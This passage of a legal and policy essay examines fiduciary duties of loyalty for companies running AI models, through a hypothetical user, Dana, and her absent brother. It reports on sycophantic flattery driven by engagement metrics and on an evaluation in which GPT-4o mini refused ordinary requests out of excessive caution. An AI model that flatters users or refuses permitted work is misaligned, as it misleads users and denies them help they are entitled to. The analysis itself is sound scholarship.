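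They objected that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. Facebook is incorporated in Delaware. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that a court there had recently said directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end" within the limits of their legal discretion. Compulsive use and divisive content can raise revenue even though they harm users, so a director who put users first might breach the duty to shareholders.

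Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, explains why in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). Corporate law places duties on directors, whereas Balkin would place new duties on the company itself. Corporate law would then require directors to ensure that the company met its obligations to users, which would give them a reason to favour users over shareholders. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Tuch seems right about the law, although directors could still look for the cheapest way to comply.

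The objection about business models is harder to answer. Khan and Pozen pointed out that only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little economic reason to put users first. They doubted that loyalty was possible without dismantling targeted advertising. Balkin had conceded in 2018 that such advertising creates a perpetual conflict of interest, but he wanted to limit how companies profit from users rather than ban the practice. Khan and Pozen wrote that if shareholders' interests still came first in practice, "it is unclear what work the concept is supposed to be doing".

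Tuch answers that a fiduciary's temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing the duty, not a reason against it. He accepts that a strict duty could cut off some sources of income, and suggests that this might be desirable. Balkin also wrote in 2020 that the fiduciary approach would transform existing business models. These replies defend a strict duty, but such a duty lacks much of the leniency that had made the grand bargain attractive. A milder duty would have been easier to enact but might have changed little.

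Khan and Pozen also thought doctors were a poor analogy for Facebook. A doctor needs sensitive facts to treat a patient, but a social network can connect people while collecting far less than Facebook does. Clients of a traditional fiduciary also understand the core terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it collected data to classify their interests and traits. An AI assistant is more like a doctor in needing sensitive facts, since it can't advise Dana about the quarrel unless she describes it. But she may know as little as Facebook's users did about what the company does with that description afterwards.

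Critics also complain that loyalty is too vague for a company to follow. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog reply in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that people could say the same of negligence, which courts have made clearer case by case. They add that a precise rule encourages companies to do as much as it allows, and that the FTC has applied a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices since 1938. This is a good defence of broad standards in general, but courts may take years to decide whether a particular way of training an assistant is disloyal, and by then its developer will probably have changed the method several times.

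Pozen argued that the free-speech benefit Balkin promised was probably illusory. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court had refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. When courts allow special rules for fiduciaries, they also stress a close personal relationship, which Facebook does not have with billions of users. The Court's 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes any rule about what an assistant may tell Dana harder to defend. Balkin's argument is more persuasive for confidentiality rules, such as a ban on selling her conversations, because the law already imposes similar duties on doctors and lawyers.

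Khan and Pozen's broadest worry was that the proposal would use up the political will for stronger measures. They preferred to compare large platforms to public infrastructure, which suggests limiting the lines of business a platform may enter. They also compared data collection to pollution, which suggests taxes on collecting data or liability for "spills". Pozen thought the grand bargain was a "raw deal for the public" because overriding state law would sideline state attorneys general and California's privacy legislation. He also saw Zuckerberg's interest as a warning.

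Balkin agreed that fiduciary duties were no substitute for competition law, but warned that competition policy alone might leave privacy threats in place or make them worse. Richards and Hartzog called this a false choice because "Even loyal companies might need to be broken up". In another post for TeachPrivacy, Solove complained that Khan and Pozen had taken the idea "far too literally" and ignored earlier versions, including his own, which did not try to apply existing fiduciary law directly. No legislature adopted the duty, so nobody can tell whether it would have displaced other reforms.

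### The duty of loyalty of Richards and Hartzog

Richards and Hartzog tried to define what loyalty would require, which they thought earlier work had left open. They distinguish obeying someone from serving that person's best interests. A lawyer must ultimately follow a client's instructions, even unwise ones, whereas the trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy a sports car and spend the money on education instead. They prefer the best-interests standard for digital companies because a company can design its product to manufacture consent. This standard can be criticized as paternalistic, but they accept paternalism as part of any duty of loyalty.

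Their duty would arise under four conditions: the company invites trust, it has control over the person's online experience and data, the person is vulnerable because of what they expose, and the person actually trusts the company with it. Dana's use of an assistant probably meets all four. The duty would extend only as far as that exposure. A dating app, for example, would have to consider its users' well-being in the relationships they seek through it, but would not have to remind them to brush their teeth.

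The duty would bar a company from designing its product or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests, and users could not waive this protection. A regulator or court could presume that certain practices were disloyal and require the company to prove them fair. Engagement metrics, such as Dana's frequent return visits, would not settle whether the product was in her best interests, even if the company offered them as proof that she was getting what she wanted.

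The duty might also make it easier to sue. Federal courts in the United States require a concrete injury, which people often struggle to show when a company misuses their data. Richards and Hartzog argue that the breach itself should count as the injury, because English and American courts have treated a fiduciary's disloyalty as a wrong for hundreds of years. If courts agreed, Dana would not need to prove that she had lost money.

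### The bills

In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, introduced the Data Care Act, which would have imposed duties of this kind on online service providers. Its 2019 version is narrower than the word "loyalty" suggests. According to the text that Richards and Hartzog quote, it would have barred a provider from using identifying data to benefit itself to the detriment of an end user only if the use also caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was "unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable end user".

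That clause would probably not have covered sycophancy. Suppose a company tunes its assistant to agree with Dana so that she keeps subscribing, and she falls out with her brother as a result. The rift is not a physical or financial harm, and a court would struggle to call the agreeable replies highly offensive, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues liked such replies. If the company had learned from its raters that people generally like agreement, it might not have used Dana's identifying data. The clause would work better against a company that secretly sold her conversations.

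Another federal bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act of 2019, used the name "duty of loyalty" for a ban on deceptive and harmful data practices. The New York Privacy Act, introduced the same year, would have gone much further, requiring companies that collected, sold or licensed consumers' personal information to act in the consumer's best interests "without regard to the interests of the entity". Few businesses that depend on advertising could have met that standard.

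None of these bills became law. Most states that did pass privacy laws instead gave consumers a set of rights and imposed obligations on businesses, often in wording borrowed from European law, as Reid Wilson (2024) describes in the *Colorado Law Review*. Most of these laws allow targeted advertising, and they don't let individuals sue. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and argued that the idea was more useful as a framework for legislation.

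It is hard to say how much Khan and Pozen's critique contributed to the proposal's failure. Many scholars accepted the critique, and William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), argues that the proposal failed because platforms lacked features that fiduciary law requires. But Richards and Hartzog point out that all kinds of privacy reform had been hard to pass even before lawmakers considered a duty of loyalty.

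### Mark's information in Dana's conversation

Dana's conversation contains a good deal about Mark, perhaps including his drinking, his debts or what he said to their mother. The usual argument for a fiduciary duty does not apply to him, because it was Dana, the user, who entrusted this information to the company.

Most versions protect Mark only indirectly. If the company must keep Dana's conversation confidential, it must also keep what she wrote about him confidential. Balkin's rule that duties run with the data would require the same of anyone who receives the conversation. Fiduciary law can also hold outsiders liable for helping to break a duty. Solove cites a 1965 case in which a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. A data broker that persuaded an AI company to hand over Dana's conversations might face a similar claim. But the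 duty is owed to Dana in each case. If the law let her consent to disclosure, she could expose Mark's secrets along with her own without his consent.

In 2018 Balkin wrote that people constantly inform on their friends and relatives, and that this information affects others who never agreed to the bargain. His 2020 essay ends by proposing that companies keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they accept fiduciary duties to their users and to "any persons whose data they collect" while doing business. Read literally, this includes Mark. Solove's 2004 version might include him too, since it depends on whose information a company uses rather than on who signed up. The New York bill used the term "consumer" rather than user, so its reach would have depended on how the courts read that word.

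If the company owed Mark a duty, it could not sell information about his debts to an advertiser or use it to manipulate him. The duty's effect on the assistant's advice to Dana is less clear. She wants the assistant to use information about Mark to help her argue against him. If loyalty to Mark forbade every use of his information that went against his interests, the assistant could hardly help her. Under a more workable reading, the company could not exploit Mark's information for its own gain, but the assistant could still tell Dana that he is a narcissist.

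Richards and Hartzog limit the duty of loyalty they propose to the relationship between a company and the people who trust it. For everyone else they rely on data-protection law, which they want alongside that duty because it applies to everyone who handles the data. The main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects any living person the data identifies, customer or not. If the GDPR applied to Dana's assistant, the company would need a legal ground for handling Mark's data. One common ground, the company's legitimate interests, requires weighing those interests against his. Mark could also ask to see the data and to have inaccurate statements corrected.

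Balkin criticises the GDPR for relying heavily on users' consent, which is a weak safeguard when people cannot judge the risks. Mark has a different problem, because Dana cannot consent for him. But the GDPR may protect him better in one respect than a fiduciary duty to Dana would. If the assistant writes that he has narcissistic personality disorder, that statement is information about him, and arguably health information, which gets stricter protection. He could therefore challenge its accuracy as well as the company's use of what Dana disclosed.

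To use these rights, Mark would first have to suspect that the conversation exists. If Dana wrote only "my brother", the company might then be unable to find him in its records. If it did find him, showing him the passage could expose what Dana had said in private, and the GDPR limits his right to a copy where providing one would harm the rights of others. American rights can be narrower. California's right to deletion, for example, covers information a business collected from the person making the request, which would exclude what Dana wrote about Mark.

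A company can avoid part of this conflict by keeping less data. Richards and Hartzog favour strict limits on how long companies hold data, since companies cannot exploit data they have deleted. Deleting the conversation after a few weeks would protect both Dana's and Mark's confidences, though it would not recall a message Dana had already sent to the family.

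## Fiduciary duties for companies that run AI assistants

Some scholars who think fiduciary duties were a poor fit for digital platforms in general believe they suit companies that run AI assistants, because people confide in an assistant much as they do in a professional. In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors called for "AI loyalty" in assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which may appear to serve their users while having conflicts of interest built into their design. Their proposal asked less of companies than later ones do. According to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), companies would at least have to show users any such conflict prominently, though they would not always have to remove it.

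### When the duty would begin

A trustee becomes a fiduciary by taking on a recognised role. No such role exists for AI companies, so someone has to decide which of their relationships with users are fiduciary.

Ian Ayres and Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Law often depends on what a person intended, but in their view an AI system intends nothing. They would therefore judge its conduct by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where it performs a fiduciary's functions. Marks agrees that fiduciary standards can be used this way, but objects that Ayres and Balkin take for granted when those standards apply.

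Marks argues that courts should decide case by case whether a company owes fiduciary duties. They would look at how the company designed and markets its assistant, how the assistant presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. People may expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor, so the company would owe duties only within the role its product took on. Marks also argues that an assistant's words can create the duty. Suppose a company sells Dana a writing tool, and the tool starts to present itself as her counsellor and urges her to trust it. The company could then owe her duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that it had not planned for.

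The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers have power over users because they control features that affect users' welfare, users cannot check how they exercise that control, and users come to rely on them over time. The relationship becomes fiduciary when the developer also undertakes, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. Control is not enough without this undertaking, since employers have control over their staff without being fiduciaries. Lange thinks developers give the undertaking through design, by building assistants that seem attentive and concerned and so invite people to depend on them.

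The two accounts would often agree. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and told it a lot about themselves, as Dana may have done. They could differ if she opened a new account and asked one question about Mark. Lange would have little reliance to point to, but Marks might still find a duty if the company had advertised the product as a family counsellor.

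They also differ on who owes the duty. Marks places it on the deployer, while Lange places it on whichever company controls the decision, so a developer would answer for its training objectives even if another firm ran the product. Lange's approach fits sycophancy better, since both training and features added to the public product can contribute to it. But he describes how companies ought to organise themselves, not what a court could order.

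Marks thinks courts can impose a fiduciary duty on AI companies now, without legislation. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), argues that courts are unlikely to do so because the law of agency, which covers people who act on another's behalf, requires direct control over the agent's actions. Benthall and Shekman note that courts may also find a fiduciary relationship outside agency law, where someone cultivates trust, claims expertise and gives advice on which another person relies. Marks's approach is therefore possible, but each case would depend on its own facts, and the company might have changed the product by the time a court ruled.

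### The four duties

Lange derives four duties from this relationship, each with measures that a company would take internally.

| Duty | What it governs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whose interests the company's decisions serve | Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the assistant; review training independently; record the basis for decisions; make identifiable people responsible |
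| Care | What the company knows when it decides | Monitor for harm across many users; look for gradual change as well as crises; plan how to intervene; let outsiders review the monitoring |
| Candour | What the company tells users | Have the assistant express only commitments the company can keep; announce and explain important changes in advance; let users keep their history |
| Good faith | The grounds on which the company changes the assistant | Review major changes and keep a record of the reasons; offer alternatives; involve users where feasible |

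The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Dana reads her conversations one at a time and may not notice her opinion of Mark getting steadily worse over several months. The company could see such a pattern across thousands of users. Lange considers the company in breach if it could look for such patterns and does not, even if its decisions turn out well.

The duty of candour applies both when someone starts using an assistant and when the company later changes it. Lange cites research on the AI companion app Replika, which found that the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose about fivefold after an undisclosed update altered how the companions behaved.

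Lange also treats flattery as a breach of candour. A company could warn people at sign-up that its assistant tends to agree with them, but they would forget the warning or assume the present conversation was an exception, so the assistant has to be candid in the conversation itself. This seems right, given how many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described an agreeable model as fair.

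### Engagement as a conflict of interest

Lange distinguishes three kinds of metric to decide when a company is being disloyal. One kind measures whether the assistant benefited the user, and loyalty requires a developer to optimise for metrics of this kind. For example, a developer might ask people a month later whether the advice about a quarrel had helped.

Satisfaction metrics, such as thumbs-up ratings, are an imperfect measure of whether an assistant benefits its users. Relying on them is at first a problem of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It can become disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because a correction would reduce engagement. On this view, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty. OpenAI would have been disloyal if it had kept the update after the complaints because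 people were using ChatGPT more.

Engagement metrics tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict of interest, because they link decisions about how the assistant treats users to the company's income. Lange adopts the rule from fiduciary law that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. Otherwise, they must neutralise it so that it does not influence their judgement or, if they cannot do that either, stop the conflicted activity.

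A company could eliminate much of the conflict of interest by keeping retention figures out of every decision about training and releases. Lange's measures for loyalty, such as separating teams, only neutralise the conflict, since the company still earns more when people return. He argues that even neutralising it is harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser, because an adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas an assistant trained for engagement has the company's interest built into its replies. If engineers can't separate the two, Lange says, the company must stop. He does not say what it must stop, but presumably he means the engagement-based training and not the whole assistant.

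### Can there be a breach without harm?

Lange holds that a company breaches its duty if it lets engagement shape its assistant, even if no user is worse off. He compares the company to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her beneficiaries have a right to decisions that her own interests did not influence.

Existing law gives him some support. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, describes a "no profit" rule, under which fiduciaries can't keep what they make from a conflicted transaction. This strictness makes practical sense, because a duty that required proof of harm would rarely help Dana. She could hardly prove that another assistant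 would have left her on better terms with Mark.

The comparison with the trustee has limits, though, because she made a particular decision in which she had a personal stake. A company that merely earns more when users return is more like a therapist who charges by the session, and not all such therapists are disloyal. Lange writes at one point that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, but he concludes that a loyal company can have commercial interests as long as it doesn't put them before the user's. These statements are easiest to reconcile if the breach is letting the conflict influence a decision.

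Suppose a company has two versions of Dana's assistant and releases one because it brings more people back. On this narrower reading, the company has breached its duty even if that version also gives better advice. The company would not have breached its duty if reviewers who never saw the retention figures had chosen the same version because it served users better, even though it would earn just as much. The narrower reading is persuasive because Dana would not have to prove harm, and profiting from an assistant would not by itself be a breach.

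But someone would still have to prove why the company made its choice. Lange writes that in commercial assistants the engagement metric is also the optimisation target, but outsiders can seldom check whether this is true of a particular product. Training on ratings can also cause sycophancy, so without internal records a court would struggle to distinguish a company that wanted more return visits from one that trusted its raters too much.

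The duty of care avoids the question of motive. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company, Zmeta, whose lawyers defend its addictive product by arguing that engagement is a sign of what users want. A court could ask how a prudent user, aware of research on addiction and well-being, would see their own interests, and find it negligent to measure those interests by engagement. This is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour. However, a negligence claim normally requires an injury, so Dana would lose the advantage of not having to show one.

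### Proposals for agents that act

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents, which can reply to messages and also carry out tasks such as booking travel. They give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other retailers on a customer's behalf. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertisers influence its recommendations.

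The proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose referral fees and similar ties, and would bar them from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermined users' interests. Companies would need informed consent to use data from a task for anything else, including training, and the user's prior approval for some high-stakes actions, such as financial ones. The duty would cover only what a user had authorised the agent to do, and would apply first in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The researchers do not think private lawsuits would be enough, because users seldom notice being steered and usually lose little each time.

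Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), released as a discussion draft in June, would let people authorise agents to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. An agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, foreseeably harm the user, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and could not use the user's data for advertising or profiling. Oddly, the ban on self-dealing mentions only benefits to the agent, which the draft defines as software, and not benefits to the company that provides it.

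Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill contains duties of this kind and is before the Senate's commerce committee. Providers would register with the FTC, which could revoke their registration for violations. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority.

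Neither proposal would do much about sycophancy. When Dana asks whether Mark is a narcissist, she isn't authorising the assistant to act for her. If she told it to post her message in a family group on Facebook, Warner's draft could apply to the posting, because Facebook is large enough. The draft would forbid the assistant to post the message if doing so would foreseeably harm Dana, but it wouldn't cover the advice that led her to write it.

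Erickson's proposed duty also covers advice, because he ties it to human-like design that encourages people to treat an assistant as an adviser. Under what he calls fiduciary design, a company could pursue engagement only where this did not conflict with users' best interests. The assistant would disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person might think the assistant was compromised. If payday lenders funded the company, for example, the assistant would have to mention this when someone asked about small-business loans. In serious cases it could decline to answer and explain why.

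Disclosure works for a conflict of interest that arises in a particular answer. It works less well for the company's interest in engagement, because a notice that the company profits when Dana comes back would apply equally to every reply, and she would soon stop reading it.

### Designing for loyalty

Benthall and Shekman offer a six-step procedure for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI system: establish the context, identify whom the system serves, assess their interests, combine those interests, align the system with them, and take appropriate care.

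The context matters because nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes. This is awkward for a general-purpose assistant, which may help the same person with her taxes and then with a family problem. Designers must also decide who the beneficiaries are, and these need not include everyone who operates the system. A medical AI, for instance, might owe loyalty to patients but only obedience to the staff who run it.

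Designers can assess beneficiaries' interests by studying what people do, what they say they prefer, or how well they are doing. Behaviour and stated preferences can mislead, since people may want a fiduciary when they can't act in their own best interests. Benthall and Shekman advise against learning continuously from live users, because the system could learn to manipulate the people whose reactions train it.

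The assessment also depends on how much the future counts. A standard formula gives the value V of a person's situation s as:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + β × E(V(s′))]

Here a is an action, r is the immediate reward, and E(V(s′)) is the expected value of the situation that follows. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. It is unrelated to the β in the earlier training formula.

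Suppose agreeing about Mark gives Dana comfort worth 5 points today but causes strain that loses her 1 point in each of the next ten weeks. If β is 0.5 per week, the later losses add up to only about 1 point, so agreeing looks worthwhile. If β is 0.95, they add up to about 7.6 points, and agreeing leaves her worse off. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary AI might learn what someone values and then advise them as if they were more patient. That could be good for Dana, but it would mean deciding for her how much today's comfort should count.

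When a system serves many people, designers have to combine their interests. Fiduciary law's duty of impartiality lets designers treat people unequally, but not out of favouritism or self-interest. In the loyalty step, designers can train the system towards the combined interests and add specific rules, such as collecting no more data than the system needs. Care means guarding against foreseeable errors, including the system finding an unintended way to score well. Benthall and Shekman stress that following the steps would not guarantee compliance while the law remains unsettled.

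### Testing for loyalty

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) tried to measure loyalty without settling whether AI companies are fiduciaries. The idea is to write specific duties into a contract and then check whether an agent's replies honour them. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work.

The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Greenwood ran it in April 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then. The instructions described the model's duties and set limits, such as $200 per purchase. Software checked for particular behaviours, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. Another OpenAI model then compared each reply with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

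GPT-4o mini passed the confirmation check every time, although some scenarios involved no purchase. The judging model gave it a pass in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. Greenwood attributes all seven failures to excessive caution. For example, GPT-4o mini refused to recommend a restaurant because its instructions approved only vendors such as Apple and Amazon. Warner's draft could encourage the same fault because it mostly lists things an agent must not do.

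The results provide little evidence about loyalty in the strict sense, because only three scenarios tested a conflict of interest. The model passed all three, but by the calculation used for the Utah pilots, a perfect record in three cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 63%. One of the passes was also generous, because the model recommended televisions without clearly disclosing any ties to sellers, which the reference answer required.

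In another scenario, a loyal agent was supposed to disclose a 5% commission that the user's request never mentioned. An earlier version of the test counted the reply as free of conflicts, which Greenwood corrected by marking the check as not applicable. A model can disclose only the conflicts it knows about. If its developer had released it because users kept coming back, the model would not know that.

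Greenwood acknowledges that the test cannot detect incentives from training and does not cover long conversations or attempts to manipulate the agent. The scenarios are hand-picked and mostly concern shopping and business rules, so a model could pass them all and still accept everything Dana says about Mark. Nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs.

### Disclaimers and locally run models

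Companies may try to avoid fiduciary duties through their terms of service. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted such duties. None expressly denied being the user's agent, but they limited their liability and left users responsible for relying on the answers. Google, for example, tells users in its terms not to rely on its services for professional advice. Paying for a better plan generally did not change this.

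Greenwood thinks such terms block the most natural route to a fiduciary duty, because they create no agency relationship. Marks and Lange would give more weight to what the company led people to expect, and Warner's draft would make its duties impossible to waive. Marks and Lange have the stronger argument when a company's design contradicts its terms. A company should not be able to present its assistant as a confidant and then rely on a paragraph that few users read. A clear reminder during the conversation should count for more than that paragraph, because it might change how much Dana relies on the answer.

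Some software companies accept duties because their customers need them to. Firms that sell to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, since the lawyers might otherwise lose legal privilege over their clients' information. Consumers have no such arrangement, and in February 2026 a federal court in New York held that privilege did not protect material a criminal defendant had produced on his own initiative with the public version of Claude. Greenwood suggests that companies could offer stronger commitments to anyone at a higher price, but Dana would then be protected only if she paid.

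Models that people run on their own computers are harder to cover. Lange limits his argument to products that a company hosts and maintains. Warner's draft includes people who operate an agent for themselves but treats them as the provider, so Dana would have to register with the FTC and would, in effect, owe the duties to herself. Neither approach clearly covers a developer that trained a downloadable model to flatter its users, even though that developer made the most important decision. A duty covering the choice of training objective would fit this case better.

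### Monitoring and paternalism

Lange accepts that a duty to look for hidden harm gives companies more power over their users, because it requires companies to watch users more closely. Anthropic's study of personal guidance was less intrusive. It used one conversation per user, which was enough to estimate how often Claude was sycophantic but not to show whether someone's view of a relative had hardened over six months. To learn that about Dana, a company would have to link her conversations over time, including everything she wrote about Mark.

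A company could instead design its product so that it can't read conversations at all. Lange would accept this if the purpose was to protect privacy, but not if it was to avoid discovering harm. The same design could therefore be proper at one company and a breach of duty at another, depending on the company's reasons, which are easy to misstate. Studying volunteers who agree to have their conversations followed would avoid some of this difficulty. Jain and colleagues collected conversations this way for two weeks, but detecting slow changes would take much longer.

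A duty to serve people's best interests may also encourage companies to overrule them. Lange's duty of good faith is partly a safeguard against this. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more because it believes this is better for users. The developer announces the change in advance and expects engagement to fall. Lange still considers this a breach, because people who chose the earlier assistant never authorised the developer to decide what was good for them.

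This is hard to reconcile with Lange's view that flattery breaches candour, since a company that finds its assistant flattering people would have to make a very similar change. Lange could reply that his example involves no known pattern of harm. He also permits changes needed to protect third parties, if that is the company's real reason. The evidence that agreeable replies make people less willing to repair a relationship would probably justify a correction, if the company explained it openly.

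Lange wants developers to consider offering users a choice of settings when a change rests mainly on the developer's view of what is good for them. Erickson similarly thinks an assistant should advise people without acting as a moral authority, for instance by answering a question about vaping while mentioning the risks. Dana could reasonably choose between a warm assistant and a blunt one, and decide for herself whether to send her message. But the company does not have to offer her a setting that makes the assistant call Mark a narcissist.

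## Whether loyalty to the user helps or harms the absent person

Whether a loyal company may hold anything back from Dana for Mark's sake depends on the scope of its duty of loyalty. Under Lange's definition, a fiduciary must not put the interests of third parties, such as Mark, ahead of the beneficiary's. Suppose the assistant could write two versions of the message to the family, one slightly better for Dana and much worse for Mark. An adviser who owed only loyalty would have to give Dana the version that is better for her, however badly it hurt Mark, because his losses wouldn't count.

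*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a related problem with AI agents that negotiate bills or make sales calls for a client. These agents talk to the other side while the client is absent, so their habit of helping whoever they are talking to works against the client. A duty of loyalty would correct that habit. In Dana's case, both the habit and the duty seem to lead the assistant to help the person it is talking to.

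### Interests and wishes

Defenders of fiduciary duties have a good reply, based on Richards and Hartzog's distinction between obeying people and serving their best interests. Dana may want to hear that Mark is a narcissist, but she is usually better off with an accurate view of her brother and a relationship she can still repair. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreeable replies made people less willing to repair relationships, so an assistant that flatters Dana may fail both her and Mark.

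Lawyers are openly partisan, but their rules of conduct, which each American state sets separately, include a version of this idea. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Advisor* (1985), a lawyer must give candid advice even if the client will dislike it, though the lawyer may put it as gently as honesty permits. The lawyer can also discuss moral considerations and effects on other people, because narrow legal advice may be of little use when those matter most. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) adds that a lawyer must pass on material information even if the client doesn't want to hear it. A lawyer could therefore warn Dana, without being disloyal to her, that her relatives will probably ask Mark for his side.

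This protects Mark only as far as his treatment affects Dana. It works fairly well for a brother she will go on seeing, less well for a former partner she will never meet again, and badly for a colleague who wants the same promotion.

The reply also risks paternalism, as Erickson acknowledges. If Dana has decided after twenty years that she wants nothing more to do with Mark, an assistant that keeps steering her towards reconciliation is serving an interest she says she doesn't have.

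### When the quarrel is a misunderstanding

The reply works best when Dana and Mark would both gain from the truth. For example, Mark may have cancelled the carer because their mother asked him to, and assumed that she had told Dana, while Dana thinks he is taking over.

An assistant loyal to Dana needs no duty to Mark to handle this well. It would suggest that she call him or their mother before writing to anyone else. The call would take little effort. If she sends an accusing message instead, she may have to retract it in front of the whole family, after Mark has been blamed for doing what his mother wanted. Flattering Dana would be disloyal to her as well as unfair to Mark.

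Nobody seems to have measured how many of the quarrels people bring to assistants are like this, so it is hard to know how much of the problem loyalty alone would solve.

### When Dana gains from a false accusation

Now suppose Mark borrowed $4,000 from their mother with her permission and paid it back, and Dana knows this. The family is about to decide who will manage their mother's money, and Dana wants to be chosen. She asks the assistant for a message that mentions the withdrawal but leaves out the repayment.

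A loyal assistant would warn her that she might be found out. Let q be the chance of that, and say that success is worth 10 points to her while exposure would cost her 40. Sending the message is in her interest when

10(1 − q) > 40q

which means when q is below 20%. If the mother is confused and Mark kept no records, it may well be lower. Mark's loss appears nowhere in the calculation, so doubling it would not change the advice.

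The company would be more straightforward if it admitted that the assistant refuses for Mark's sake. A defender of the reply could instead say that the message is never good for Dana, because her real interests include being an honest sister. But this defense counts fairness to Mark among Dana's interests by definition, and it makes the company the judge of what kind of person she ought to be.

### When she may be in danger

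In a third version of the story, Dana writes that Mark has been coming into her house while she is out and that she is afraid of him. She may be describing abuse, or Mark may have a key and be collecting their mother's things. The assistant can ask her more questions, but her answers won't settle which is true.

Loyalty to the user and fairness to the absent man both favour helping her get to safety on her word alone. They favour different responses when she asks for a message warning the relatives that he is dangerous.

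Let p be the chance that Mark is dangerous. Suppose the warning is worth 20 points to Dana if he is. If he isn't, she loses 2 points in trust and he loses 18. An assistant that counts only Dana's interests would help send the warning when 20p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p is above about 9%. Counting Mark's loss equally raises the threshold to 50%. When p is between those two thresholds, a purely loyal assistant would help send a warning that is more likely to be false than true.

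Different wording can narrow the gap. The message could say that Mark has twice been in the house without Dana's knowledge and that this frightened her, and make no claim about what he intends. Suppose Dana keeps 18 of the 20 points with this version if he is dangerous, and Mark loses only 3 if he isn't. An assistant that weighed their interests equally would prefer the careful version unless it was at least 88% sure that he was dangerous. One that considered only Dana's interests would always prefer the stronger version, but she would lose at most 2 points if it sent the careful one. These figures are invented. A warning that is too mild could be disastrous if relatives then let Mark in, so the careful version should also ask them not to give him a key.

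### What lawyers may not do for a client

Real professions limit loyalty, so a purely loyal adviser exists only in theory. A comment in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (1985) requires lawyers to "subordinate the interests of others to those of the client" but forbids them to disregard other people's rights.

*Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (Supreme Court of Missouri, 1985) sets the most useful of these limits for Mark. A lawyer acting for a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to someone else, and a partly true but misleading statement can count as false. So Dana's lawyer could not write to the family about the $4,000 and leave out the repayment. But lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to an opponent, so the lawyer could leave out the money altogether and argue that Dana is better with accounts.

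Missouri also bars lawyers from using means that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden someone. The North Dakota Supreme Court's *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (2006) gives examples such as raising irrelevant matters to degrade a witness. If Dana wanted to bring up Mark's divorce only to humiliate him, a lawyer who followed this rule would refuse. But the rule is narrow. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* explains that the rule allows aggressive but lawful advocacy and does not require lawyers to put third persons above the client. Dana's message has a genuine purpose, her mother's care, so the rule would allow most of what she might say against Mark.

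These rules would protect Mark from deliberate lies and pure spite. They would protect him much less if Dana sincerely believed a false story, because the truthfulness rule covers statements the lawyer knows are false, and an assistant that had heard only one side would seldom know the story was false.

The law can tolerate such partisan lawyers partly because a court hears the other side. In a lawsuit, Mark would learn what Dana had accused him of, and he could hire his own lawyer and respond before anyone decided. A family has no such procedure, and his aunt may have made up her mind before he hears about the message. An assistant that helps write the message should therefore follow a stricter rule than a lawyer does about claims it can't check. It could mostly meet that rule by presenting those claims as Dana's own and leaving out any diagnosis.

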